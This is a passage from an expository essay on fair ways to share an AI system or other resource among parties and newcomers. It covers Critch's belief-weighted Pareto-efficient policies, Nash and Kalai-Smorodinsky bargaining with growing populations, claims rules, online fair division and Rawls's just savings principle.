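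If a trillion future people each had a delegate in the parliament, the eight billion people now alive would hold less than 1% of the votes. The delegates for future people would also have to represent estimated wishes, since future people don't yet have minds from which to extrapolate those wishes.

The commenter proposed another standard. If the aim is to prevent conflict over AI, everyone should get enough influence to have no reason to obstruct the project. Equal votes don't achieve this, because they greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. But this standard, like Kosoy's appeal to consent, would give future people no votes.

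## An AI built by parties who disagree about the facts

The parties who share an AI may disagree about facts as well as goals. Two governments, for example, could want different things from a joint system and also expect it to find different things when it starts work. The bargaining rules described so far compare expected utilities but don't specify whose probabilities to use in calculating them.

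*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what a machine must do to be Pareto efficient for two parties who disagree about the facts. The users are the parties who build or buy the machine, and the results extend to any number of them. If they can't agree on how it should behave, each gets its own machine. Critch pointed out that for two nations, this could mean an arms race that leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. MIRI, the AI research institute where he worked, added that developers already have strong reasons to collaborate, because whether a superintelligence shares anyone's values matters far more than whose values it shares.

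### Weights that follow the evidence

Before switching the machine on, the parties choose a complete policy, which fixes what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. Pareto efficiency has its usual meaning, except that each party calculates its expected utility from its own beliefs. Critch proved that a policy for Alice and Bob is efficient exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ for which every action maximizes

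w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here P₁ is the probability Alice had assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given the actions it took. E₁ is her expected utility from the action under consideration, using her own beliefs updated on those observations. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for Bob. The formula is recursive because E₁ and E₂ depend on what the machine will do later, so one solves it backwards from the last step.

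Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and each day Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.3. A rainy day multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.3, so the ratio is 3:1 after one rainy day and 243:1 after five. A dry day multiplies Alice's weight by 0.1 and Bob's by 0.7, which moves the ratio by a factor of 7 in Bob's favour and undoes nearly two rainy days.

The proof has three steps.

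1. The machine can pick between policies at random before it starts, so the set of expected utilities that the parties can reach is convex. Every efficient point of such a set maximizes some weighted sum of the two expected utilities.
2. Critch imagines a coin that lands on Alice's side with probability w₁. If it does, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility function matters. Otherwise, the world works as Bob believes and only his matters. A single decision-maker who couldn't see the coin would maximize the same weighted sum.
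3. This decision-maker should choose the best action at every step, given the evidence so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on Alice's side is now proportional to w₁P₁, and the probability that it landed on Bob's is proportional to w₂P₂. These are the shifting weights.

The coin is imaginary. Critch notes that people often consider it a mistake to mix facts and values in this way, and Alice being right about the weather is no evidence that her goals are better. An efficient machine favours her goals anyway, because a machine that didn't would have looked worse to both parties at the start.

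### The cost of fixed weights

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂, so the ratio between the weights never changes and the rule reduces to the fixed weighted sum that Harsanyi's theorem supports. Critch uses an example to show what goes wrong when their beliefs differ. A robot must divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see it as red, and Bob is 90% sure that the robot will see it as green.

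A robot that gives Alice and Bob equal, fixed weights cuts the cake in half whatever colour it sees, so each of them gets 20. If one person's weight is more than twice the other's, that person always gets the whole cake. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs. Critch shows that no robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can do this well for both.

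The better policy amounts to a bet on the colour. At every step, an efficient machine settles every such bet that it can and that both parties would want. But the bet is worthwhile only if the parties disagree strongly enough. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, betting the whole cake would be worth 18 to each, and a robot with equal starting weights would cut it in half instead. The weights would still move to 3:2 once the robot saw the colour, but that isn't enough to change what it does.

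### Guarantees before and after the event

Both parties can expect to gain influence, because each uses its own forecast. In the rain example, Alice will have 75% of the weight after one rainy day and 12.5% after one dry day. By her forecast, this averages 69%, up from 50%. Bob will have the remaining 25% or 87.5%, which also averages 69% by his forecast. They can't both be right, since their shares always add up to 100%.

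Bob thinks the chance of five rainy days in a row is about 1 in 400, so he may readily accept a policy that leaves him almost nothing if that happens. Suppose the machine divides a single resource, and each person's utility is the square root of their share. The shares are then proportional to the squares of the weights. Bob gets half if the machine divides the resource immediately, 10% if it waits until after one rainy day, and less than 0.002% if it waits until after five.

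Economists call a guarantee *ex ante* if it covers what a person expects before the event, and *ex post* if it covers what the person actually gets. As Critch acknowledged, efficiency alone provides neither, so the parties have to bargain over the starting weights. He left open how to ensure that both parties expect at least as much as their fallback. The Nash solution could do this. If the fallback is no cake, it gives Alice and Bob an expected 27 each. But one of them will still end up with no cake, and that person would have been better off if the robot had cut the cake in half.

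In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) suggested that making such bets explicit could help negotiators write contracts that appeal to both sides, provided the parties remain willing to honour the contract after someone has lost, when the loser may want to back out.

### How the losing side sees it

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) examines when the losing side would notice. It simulates a frozen lake, a grid on which a software agent moves towards one of two goals. The first party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move has a 20% chance of sending it to the wrong neighbouring square.

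In a run where every move worked, the agent started towards goal 2 and turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success multiplied the second party's weight relative to the first's by 0.8, so eight successes cut this relative weight to 17% of its starting value. In a run on slippery ice, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

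At each point in these runs, Desai and colleagues used 100 simulations to estimate how much reward the losing party would still expect, given its own beliefs. On the slippery ice, the first party's expected reward collapsed immediately. In the other run, the second party stayed optimistic until the agent turned away from that party's goal, even though the party's weight had been falling since the first move. A party may therefore lose most of its influence while it still expects to do well.

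The experiment is only a small illustration, and in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer asked for more. Another doubted that people would insist on efficiency, since they often prefer a fairer outcome to an efficient one that favours someone else. A third liked the idea that parties would have a reason to report their beliefs honestly, because inaccurate beliefs reduce their weight.

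In the cake example, Alice can gain by lying about her beliefs. Suppose she pretends to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake looks green, the weights are then 5:9, which is not lopsided enough for Bob to get all of it. Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and half if it looks green. By her true beliefs, this is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27. Bob's expectation drops to 18, which is less than he would get if the cake were always cut in half. Critch listed the incentive to lie about beliefs among the problems his theorem does not solve.

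### Consent based on a mistake

In a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Critch said he did not mean the theorem as a recommendation. He cared about efficiency because a plan that wastes possible gains is more likely to give somebody less than their fallback, and then the parties won't cooperate. But he worried that people would sign up to a system because it looked excellent by their own beliefs, and that those with false beliefs would end up much worse off. He saw a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, and did not know how to balance the two.

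Filan replied that people already live with institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market. Critch answered that there have been revolts against the stock market too, such as Occupy Wall Street. He worried that the institutions best at forecasting could accumulate most of the resources. Filan noted that someone who knows little about individual companies can still do reasonably well by buying an index fund, which holds shares in many companies.

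Filan also asked whether lasting disagreement makes sense. A theorem by Robert Aumann implies that rational people who started from the same assumptions can't go on disagreeing once each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Critch considered both conditions unrealistic because people start from different assumptions and seldom know exactly what they disagree about, since they may be using words differently. This objection also counts against his own theorem, which assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs in this way and have nothing left to learn from each other.

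If the parties can still learn from each other, they could share what they know instead of betting on it. Critch suggests in his paper that Alice might give up some of her weight in return for Bob's information, and in the interview he hoped that others would design ways for the parties to share what they know. He said that by then the work had attracted scattered interest, but no concentrated effort to continue it.

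Another suggestion is to give each person an equally capable AI adviser that bets for them, much like the AI lawyers Kosoy proposed. This would stop skilled forecasters from taking influence from everybody else. If the advisers started from the same assumptions and shared all their evidence, they would agree, and the weights would stop changing. But a client who was still sure the weather would be dry would think the adviser had turned down a good bet, so the policy would no longer be efficient according to the clients' own beliefs.

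### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer betting the cake to cutting it, but only because each expects the other to lose. Economists call this *spurious unanimity*, and they disagree about whether a group should act on it. One possible test is whether any shared belief would make both of them want the bet. Alice wants it only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third, so no shared belief would make them both want it. An arbitrator who applied this test would cut the cake.

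The rule in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), which averages everyone's beliefs and adds up their utilities on a common scale, would also split the cake. The average probability of red is 50%, so the bet appears to be worth 15 to each person, less than the 20 from half a cake. The rule protects the eventual loser, but it overrides both people's preference for the bet.

This conflict is hard to avoid. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) cites a 1979 article by Hylland and Zeckhauser on the impossibility of combining a group's beliefs and values separately. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who may be unsure which probabilities to use. It requires the group to follow unanimous preferences and to rank one option at least as high as another only if at least one member does.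 The group can then respect everyone's preferences only if all its members share a single set of probabilities.

Critch's machine avoids the problem because it never combines beliefs separately from values. It uses Alice's beliefs to serve Alice and Bob's to serve Bob, and acts on their agreement even when that agreement is spurious. Other work weakens the unanimity requirement. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes a result in which a weaker requirement still ensures that the group's beliefs are a mixture of its members' beliefs. Alice and Bob as a group could then use any probability of red from 10% to 90%.

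### Users who inherit a lost bet

Suppose Carol is Bob's daughter, born after the five rainy days, and the machine serves her only through the weight Bob left her. She starts with 1/244 of the total. Bob chose the bet and expected to gain from it, but Carol had no say and might have forecast rain as confidently as Alice did. One could defend the shifting weights by arguing that Bob should be free to gamble with his own influence, but this doesn't justify his gambling with Carol's. Bob could say that the bet was good for his descendants when he made it, but that was true only by his forecast, and Alice's forecast implied that it was bad for them.

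The parties could limit how much anyone can lose, but by their own beliefs this would reduce what they expect to gain. If Alice and Bob must each get at least half the cake, for example, both give up an expected gain of 7. A limit would also weaken the reward for accurate forecasts. Still, people who have lost all influence over the machine have little reason to cooperate with those who control it, so even the likely winners might want a limit.

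Alternatively, Carol could have a weight from the start, with a trustee who makes forecasts for her. If the trustee always uses the weighted average of the other parties' forecasts, her share of the total never changes. This resembles buying an index fund. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 40% of the weight and Carol has 20%. The trustee gives rain a probability of 0.6. After a rainy day, Alice has 60%, Bob has 20% and Carol still has 20%. If the trustee recalculates the average every day, five rainy days leave Alice with almost 80%, Bob with 0.3% and Carol with 20%.

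The trustee protects Carol from losses on bets that others made. But her 20% has to come from Alice and Bob, and Critch's theorem gives them no reason to provide it.

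## Dividing a fixed supply when newcomers arrive

One branch of bargaining theory studies how much each existing participant should give up when everybody accepts a newcomer as a full participant. Thomson and Lensberg develop it at book length in *Axiomatic Theory of Bargaining with a Variable Number of Agents*. They state axioms about how a rule should respond when the number of bargainers changes, and use them to give new justifications for all the major solutions.

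The theory covers a narrow case. The newcomer brings no resources, and the incumbents' earlier problem is the part of the new problem in which she gets nothing. Her arrival cancels the old agreement, and everyone gets a utility of 0 if the new talks fail. The theory therefore assumes there is no standing contract like the one that could have left the clinic's third doctor with no time.

### Who pays for the newcomer

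Suppose Alice wants the clinic's machine to read scans and Bob wants it to draft letters. Each person's utility is the fraction of the night the machine spends on their task, so their utilities x₁ and x₂ sum to at most 1. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give (1/2, 1/2).

Carol then joins the clinic. She needs the same scans as Alice, and reading a scan once serves them both. If the machine spends a fraction t of the night on scans, the three utilities are (t, 1 − t, t). The Nash solution maximizes t²(1 − t), which gives t = 2/3 and utilities of (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), so Carol's arrival helps Alice and hurts Bob. Everyone's largest possible gain is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays at t = 1/2, with utilities of (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

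William Thomson ruled out the Nash outcome in 1983, in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*. His principle was that everybody should contribute if supporting an additional person requires sacrifices. The formal axiom, population monotonicity, is weaker because it allows one incumbent to make the entire sacrifice as long as no other incumbent gains.

Thomson proved that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution combines this axiom with efficiency, anonymity, continuity and independence from the units in which people measure their utilities. The solution gives everyone an equal fraction of their largest possible gain. A newcomer adds nothing to the supply, so her arrival doesn't change anyone else's largest possible gain, and the fraction can't rise when there is one more person to include.

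With three or more people, "efficient" here means only that no other outcome makes everybody better off. Suppose Alice and Bob compete for the machine, while Carol wants only a desk that nobody else needs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives all three a utility of 1/2, so Carol gets half the benefit of her desk and the rest is wasted. A sensible clinic would give her the whole desk, but it would have to add that to the rule.

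The Nash outcome in the scan example may not be unfair, since an hour of scans now helps two people instead of one. The ten future doctors in the first clinic example showed the problem with a rule that ignores this. The better objection is that the Nash solution gives both Alice and Bob a reason to fill the clinic with people who share their needs. If Alice recruited nine such people, for example, the scans' share of the night would rise to 10/11.

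Population monotonicity removes that incentive but creates another, which is to keep newcomers out. No incumbent can gain from an arrival, so none has a selfish reason to admit anyone, and those who stand to lose will want to refuse. The axiom helps incumbents share the loss after they have decided to admit a newcomer, but it doesn't help her get admitted.

### Agreements that survive a departure

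Participants may also finish bargaining at different times. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have agreed on the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome, and Carol signs a contract for her utility of 1/2 before the others sign. The machine must now spend at least half the night on scans. Alice could still get the whole night, but Bob can't get more than half of it. If they apply the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to what is left, each gets two thirds of their largest possible gain, which is 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob. Bob's utility falls from 1/2 to 1/3 only because Carol signed early.

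Under the Nash solution, Carol's early signature would have made no difference. Her contract would have reserved two thirds of the night for scans. Alice and Bob would then choose the share of the night for scans, x, to maximize x(1 − x) with x at least 2/3, which gives x = 2/3, the same as before.

This comparison relies on *multilateral stability*, the axiom that the chosen outcome should be best for the whole problem and also "for the subproblem faced by any subgroup" (*Stability and the Nash solution*, 1989, a chapter of Thomson and Lensberg's book). The subproblem contains every feasible outcome that gives the people outside the subgroup exactly what the agreement gave them.

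Lensberg's *Stability and the Nash solution* (1988) proves that only the Nash solution satisfies multilateral stability, efficiency, anonymity and independence of the units of utility. Stability, which the article takes from Harsanyi, replaces the contraction independence axiom in Nash's original proof. People who reject contraction independence may find it easier to accept stability, which requires that the agreement still hold for everyone else when somebody takes their share and leaves.

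Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, sketches a proof that uses stability only for pairs and adds continuity (a small change in the feasible set can't make the outcome jump). The proof starts with any two-person problem and rescales the utilities so that its Nash solution is (1/2, 1/2). As in Nash's own proof, the feasible set then lies under a straight line, here the one where the utilities add up to 1. The aim is to show that any rule with these properties must choose (1/2, 1/2).

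In an easy three-person problem, the third person can have any utility up to 1 without limiting the first two, who can divide a total of 1 however they like. Efficiency and anonymity give the solution (1/2, 1/2, 1). In a slightly changed version, the first two are confined to their original feasible set if the third person takes the full 1, but they regain nearly all the missing options if he accepts slightly less. This version is almost identical to the easy problem, so by continuity its solution is close to (1/2, 1/2, 1), and Vartiainen constructs the problem so that the third person still gets exactly 1.

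He then leaves with it, and the remaining two face their original problem. By stability, the solution to that problem is what they were just assigned, which is close to (1/2, 1/2). The change to the easy problem can be made as small as one likes without altering the original problem, so the original problem's solution must be exactly (1/2, 1/2). For larger groups, a second step shows that if every pair is at the Nash solution of its two-person problem, the whole group is at its Nash solution, provided the boundary of the feasible set is smooth.

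Letting people leave early also affects the outcome of negotiations. Vartiainen shows that when three or more people take turns making offers and all must agree, almost any division can be an equilibrium, because the players can threaten to punish whoever departs from it. He reports Krishna and Serrano's result that these threats no longer work if anyone who accepts an offer may leave with their share. The equilibrium is then unique, and it approaches the Nash solution as the delay between offers shrinks.

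### Why no rule has everything

Suppose a rule is efficient, anonymous, continuous and unaffected by the choice of units. Thomson's theorem shows that if the rule is also population monotonic, it must be the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and Lensberg's shows that if it is also stable, it must be the Nash solution. These are different rules, so no rule with these four properties satisfies both axioms. A clinic that wants the four properties therefore has to choose between protecting incumbents from losing while others gain and keeping agreements from depending on the order in which people sign.

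One way around this problem is to compare utilities between people. The egalitarian solution gives everyone an equal gain, which can't rise when there are more people to provide for, so the solution is population monotonic. It also comes close to stability. If someone leaves with their share, the others can still have what they were assigned, so the solution to their remaining problem gives them at least that much. *Problems of Fair Division and the Egalitarian Solution* (Lahiri, 1999) gives simple proofs of two theorems that single out the egalitarian solution in this setting.

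One set of axioms that does so combines population monotonicity with symmetry, weak efficiency and contraction independence. The argument again uses imaginary people. Suppose the egalitarian solution gives two incumbents (1, 1), and no feasible outcome gives them a total of more than 4. Two newcomers then arrive, and the four people can reach any utilities that add up to 4. Symmetry and efficiency give each of them 1. The next step removes options until the incumbents face exactly their original problem when the newcomers get nothing, but keeps the outcome in which everyone gets 1. By contraction independence, that outcome is still the solution. By population monotonicity, the arrival can't have benefited the incumbents, so each must have had at least 1 before it. If (1, 1) is fully efficient in their original problem, it is the only outcome that gives them this.

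| Rule | Comparable utilities needed? | No incumbent gains from an arrival? | Agreement unchanged if someone leaves with their share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | No | No | Yes |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | Yes | Yes | Those who stay may gain but never lose |

Leximin, a variant of the egalitarian solution, avoids waste by making the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Thomson and Lensberg found a set of axioms that only leximin satisfies. In *Truncated Leximin solutions*, Driesen (2016) drops efficiency from their list and finds that the remaining axioms also allow rules that cap everyone's leximin payoff at a fixed level. A clinic that expects more doctors might want such a cap because whatever lies above it stays free for them, though a cap seems pointless for a closed group.

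### How much an incumbent is sure to keep

Population monotonicity restricts who may gain when newcomers arrive, but it does not limit how much anyone may lose. *Guarantee structures for problems of fair division* (Thomson and Lensberg, 1983) introduced a way to measure this possible loss. When m newcomers join n incumbents, a rule's guarantee is the smallest fraction of their earlier utility that any incumbent can end up with, across all possible problems. The rule's guarantee structure lists these fractions for every n and m.

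When m newcomers arrive, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution guarantees that each incumbent keeps at least 1/(m + 1) of what they had. Suppose everyone's utility is scaled so that their largest possible gain is 1, and each incumbent had λ before the newcomers arrived. A lottery can combine the old outcome with outcomes in which one of the newcomers gets 1. If its probabilities give everyone the same expected utility, each person gets λ/(1 + mλ), so the solution gives them at least this much. An incumbent therefore keeps at least 1/(1 + mλ) of what they had. This fraction is smallest when λ = 1, which means that the incumbents had no conflict with each other before.

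No efficient and anonymous rule can guarantee more. Suppose one incumbent has the whole machine, the other incumbents need nothing that anyone else wants, and m newcomers value the machine just as she does. The m + 1 people who want it must get equal shares, so she keeps 1/(m + 1) of it.

For the Nash solution, measure utilities so that everyone gets 1 after the arrivals. No feasible outcome then gives the group a total above n + m, as in the proof of Nash's theorem, so the incumbents' earlier utilities can't have added up to more than that. An outcome that gave each incumbent 1 was also available before, and the rule passed it over. This implies that the reciprocals of the earlier utilities add up to at most n. The largest earlier utility that meets both conditions gives the guarantee:

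[n(m + 2) − √(nm(nm + 4n − 4))] / [2(n + m)]

With two incumbents and one newcomer, the incumbents' earlier utilities sum to at most 3, and the reciprocals of those utilities sum to at most 2. In the extreme case, the earlier utilities are 2.37 and 0.63. Both incumbents end up with 1, so one keeps 42% of her earlier utility and the other gains 58%. Bob kept two thirds of his in the scan example, a smaller loss than in the extreme case.

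The egalitarian solution does not guarantee existing users any minimum fraction of their original utility when a newcomer arrives. Suppose Alice has the whole night, with a utility of 1, and a newcomer would get a utility of only 0.01 from the whole night. To equalize their gains, the rule gives the newcomer 99% of the time, which leaves both of them with about 0.01. A newcomer who got even less utility from the night would leave Alice with even less.

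These figures are for the incumbent who keeps the smallest fraction. The ranking of the two rules reverses if we instead compare the lowest possible average fraction across all incumbents. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, all incumbents keep the same fraction, so the average can also fall to 1/(m + 1). Under the Nash solution, the average can't fall below n/(n + m).

| Incumbents | Newcomers | Worst-hit incumbent keeps, Kalai-Smorodinsky | Worst-hit incumbent keeps, Nash | Incumbents' average, Kalai-Smorodinsky | Incumbents' average, Nash |
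|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 42% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 39% | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 50% |

In the third row, ten doctors all rely on the same scans, and the machine spends every night on them. Then a newcomer arrives who wants letters. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives letters half the night, so each of the ten doctors loses half of their utility. The Nash solution gives letters 1/11 of the night. I would not want to be the newcomer under the Nash solution or one of the ten under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Neither rule's guarantee was designed with the newcomer in mind, but both give her at least 1/(n + m) of her largest possible gain, and in this example the Nash solution gives her exactly that.

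*Bargaining solutions and relative guarantees* (1989) compares the losses of two incumbents. The relative guarantee is the smallest possible ratio between the fractions they keep. It equals 1 for the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, under which both incumbents always keep the same fraction. For the Nash solution with two incumbents and one newcomer, it is 0.42/1.58, or about 0.27, under the conditions above.

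### Claims instead of utilities

Guarantees are easier to apply when people have claims to a definite amount of something, as the creditors of a bankrupt firm do. *Wary of the worst* (Harless, 2017) studies such claims when m new claimants join n incumbents and the amount to divide stays fixed. It finds the same two limits. No rule can guarantee each incumbent more than 1/(1 + m) of their earlier award, and no rule can guarantee that the share incumbents keep of their earlier awards averages more than n/(n + m).

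Suppose the machine is free for 12 hours a night. Alice has a claim to 3 hours and Bob to 9, so both get everything they claim. Carol then arrives with a claim to 12. Three well-known rules divide the night as follows.

| Rule | Alice (claims 3) | Bob (claims 9) | Carol (claims 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Talmud rule | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

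Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same number of hours, but nobody gets more than they claim. Constrained equal losses subtracts the same number of hours from every claim, but no award falls below zero. The Talmud rule, named after the examples in the Talmud that it explains, equalizes awards until everyone has half of their claim, then equalizes losses.

Harless proves that, among consistent rules that respond smoothly to changes in the supply, only constrained equal awards gives incumbents the best possible average guarantee. Consistency, the counterpart of stability for claims, means that if someone leaves with their award and the others divide the rest again by the same rule, nobody's award changes. Constrained equal losses guarantees incumbents nothing, as in Alice's case.

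But protecting incumbents can be unfair to the newcomer. Suppose the machine has only 4 free hours, Alice and Bob claim 1 hour each, and Carol claims 10. Under constrained equal awards, Alice and Bob get their full hour each, while Carol gets 2 and bears the entire shortfall. Harless therefore adds a dual guarantee, which applies the same test to losses so that incumbents share them. The Talmud rule is the only consistent rule that makes both guarantees as large as possible. Here it gives Alice and Bob half an hour each and Carol 3 hours.

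This is the most even-handed treatment of incumbents and newcomers in this literature, but it depends on everyone having a claim that others recognize. A doctor with a contract has such a claim, but someone else has to decide how many hours to claim for a person who hasn't arrived yet.

### When nobody can take anything back

So far, incumbents have had to return part of what they had. Often they can't or won't, because they have already used it or have a contract. In *No Agent Left Behind* (2014), Ian Kash, Ariel Procaccia and Nisarg Shah study how to divide several computing resources among people who arrive one at a time, when allocations can grow but never shrink. They assume that each person needs the resources in fixed proportions and that everyone knows how many people will eventually arrive.

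Their mechanism measures each person's allocation by their *dominant share*, which is their share of the resource they need most. When the kth of n people arrives, it does the following.

1. It releases a total of k/n of every resource, including what people already hold.
2. It raises the smallest dominant share among the people present. When that person catches up with the next smallest, it raises both together, and so on.
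3. It stops when one of the resources reaches the limit of k/n.

Suppose the clinic expects three doctors, and the resources are processor time and memory. Alice needs nine times as large a share of the processor as of the memory, and Bob needs the reverse. When Alice arrives, she gets a third of the processor. When Bob arrives, the mechanism raises him to a third of the memory, then raises both of them until each has a dominant share of 0.6. Together they then use 0.6 + 0.067 = 0.667 of each resource, which is the limit at this stage. Carol arrives last, with the same needs as Alice. Only a third of the processor is left, so Carol's dominant share is 0.33, while Alice keeps 0.6.

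Carol does exactly as well as she would with a third of every resource, and the mechanism guarantees this minimum to everyone, whatever the others need. She has good reason to envy Alice, who has the same needs but almost twice the resources. The mechanism allows such envy only towards people who came earlier and have received nothing since the envious person arrived. It uses the released resources efficiently at every step, and nobody can gain by misreporting what they need.

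Kash, Procaccia and Shah prove that some compromise of this kind is unavoidable, because no mechanism can both use the released resources efficiently at every step and prevent all envy. In the clinic, after Bob arrives, at least one of the two must have a dominant share of 0.6 or more, since otherwise giving both of them 0.6 would be better for both. If Carol turns out to have the same needs as that person, she will envy them unless she also gets at least 0.6, but together they would then need at least 1.2 times the whole resource.

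The other mechanism prevents envy but gives up some efficiency. At each step, it holds back enough to give every later arrival as large a dominant share as the people already present, whatever the later arrivals need. In the clinic, it stops Alice and Bob at 0.47 each. When Carol arrives, she also gets 0.47, the same as if all three had started together. Until then, some of the machine stands idle, and if Carol never comes, Alice and Bob get less than they could have without anyone benefiting.

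This seems to me the more attractive of the two for future users, but only if the forecast is good. Both mechanisms require knowing n. If nobody knows how many people will arrive, the clinic could try to keep the division of a single resource reasonably fair to those present by promising that when k people have arrived, each will have at least a fraction c of an equal share. The kth arrival must then get at least c/k of the supply, and these amounts can't add up to more than the total. If up to 10 people may come, c can be at most 0.34. The limit falls to 0.19 for 100 people and 0.13 for 1,000.

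### Disturbing one person at a time

Allowing limited reallocation improves these numbers a great deal. *Dynamic Fair Division with Minimal Disruptions*, by Eric Friedman, Christos-Alexandros Psomas and Shai Vardi (2015), examines how fair a division can remain if each arrival may disturb the allocations of only a few existing participants.

In the simplest case, there is a single resource and each arrival reduces only one existing person's share. Splitting equal shares in half works badly, because two halves become a half and two quarters. Choosing unequal shares so that there is always a large one to split works better. With n people, the shares can be log₂(1 + 1/j) for j from n to 2n − 1, which add up to 1. Two people then have 0.585 and 0.415. A third person splits the 0.585 share into 0.322 and 0.263, and a fourth splits the 0.415 share into 0.222 and 0.193.

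The smallest share is 79% of an equal share when there are three people and 77% when there are four. It never falls below 72%, however many people arrive. No scheme that disturbs one person at a time can guarantee more in the long run, because a share can be split only if it is at least twice the guaranteed minimum, and meeting this requirement as the group doubles in size takes the whole supply.

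Under this scheme, an incumbent loses nearly half of her share at once, but only about once each time the group doubles, and the other incumbents lose nothing when she does. The scheme satisfies population monotonicity because no incumbent gains when someone joins, but it violates Thomson's principle that everybody should contribute. Whether that is acceptable probably depends on how disruptive reallocation is. If reallocating computing time means stopping a long job, ten people may well prefer an occasional large loss to a small one every time somebody joins.

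Some decisions can't be divided, but a group that makes many of them can compensate the losers later. In *Perpetual Voting* (2020), Martin Lackner studies voting rules that take earlier results into account. One gives each voter a weight of 1/(w + 1), where w is the number of earlier decisions that went their way. If three doctors always want one thing and a fourth always wants another, the fourth never wins under simple majority voting but wins about one decision in four under this rule. Suppose a fifth doctor with different wishes joins after 100 decisions, of which the majority has won 75. If the rule counts her as having won none, her weight is 1 while the three have a combined weight of 0.04, and she wins the next 25 decisions in a row. This treats her as if she had lost 100 votes, although she wasn't there to be affected by them. That is easier to defend if she now has to live with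 the results of those votes. Otherwise, the group could start her with the average weight of the others.

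## Contracts with people who are not yet born

The rules for admitting newcomers all apply only once the newcomer has arrived with preferences of her own. Carol, who will be born after the others have made their choices, may need protection decades before her birth, and some of those choices determine whether she exists at all. Philosophers who base justice on a social contract have argued about people in her situation since the 1970s. Their contracts resemble the bargains described so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the situation a contract starts from, such as a "state of nature" without cooperation, is what bargaining theorists call the no-agreement position. It is unclear whether someone who does not exist can have a no-agreement position.

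### Choosing without knowing one's generation

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), John Rawls avoids bargaining with the unborn by imagining people who choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or generation. One principle they choose for dealings among contemporaries is the difference principle, which is to make the prospects of the worst-off group as good as possible.

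Rawls saw that the difference principle fails between generations. Suppose every generation consumes 10 if nobody saves. If the first generation saves 1 and each later one passes on the equivalent, the first consumes 9 and each later generation consumes 11. The difference principle would forbid this saving because it makes the first generation the worst off, and nobody born later can compensate them. A society that applied the principle across time would stay too poor to support just institutions.

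Adding up everyone's welfare has the opposite problem of requiring too much of the living, because a small sacrifice now can benefit a great many people later. Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* describes a model of Kenneth Arrow's in which maximizing total welfare requires the living to save at least two thirds of what they produce, which Arrow called an unacceptable strain.

Rawls's alternative is the just savings principle, which sets a rate of saving for each level of wealth, low for poor societies and higher for richer ones. The parties choose the rates by weighing what they would put aside for their children and grandchildren against what they would feel entitled to claim from their own parents and grandparents. Once a society has secure just institutions and the means to maintain them, net saving can fall to zero.

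Rawls gave no figures, but he said the principle entitles a future person to just institutions and the material base they require, including knowledge and skills as well as factories. She isn't entitled to be rich, and Rawls thought average income at the final stage might not be very high. The first generation may save for later ones without receiving anything in return. He accepted this as a consequence of time running in only one direction.

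### Why the parties would agree to save

Rawls assumed that all the parties belong to the same generation, though they don't know which. This creates a difficulty. No agreement can change whether their ancestors saved, so the parties could do best for themselves by agreeing that nobody has to save.

In the 1971 first edition, Rawls solved this by treating the parties as something like heads of families, who care about at least the next generation or two. That makes the unborn depend on the affection of the living, as they do in Kosoy's bargain. Partridge, in *Rawls and Posterity*, objects that the parties should not be motivated by concern for particular descendants, because the veil of ignorance is supposed to hide particular attachments. He would replace that concern with a general need people have to care about causes and institutions that will outlast them.

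The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Partridge quotes, thought the parties needed no such motive. If they are choosing a rule for every generation, they wouldn't want one that lets a generation use everything up, because it would have allowed their ancestors to leave them nothing.

Rawls moved towards this view. The revised edition, most of which dates from 1975, keeps the family ties but also requires the parties to choose a principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he dropped the family ties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains, he had decided that the parties should assume everyone complies with whatever they choose. How to respond if earlier generations broke the rules by failing to save is then a separate question.

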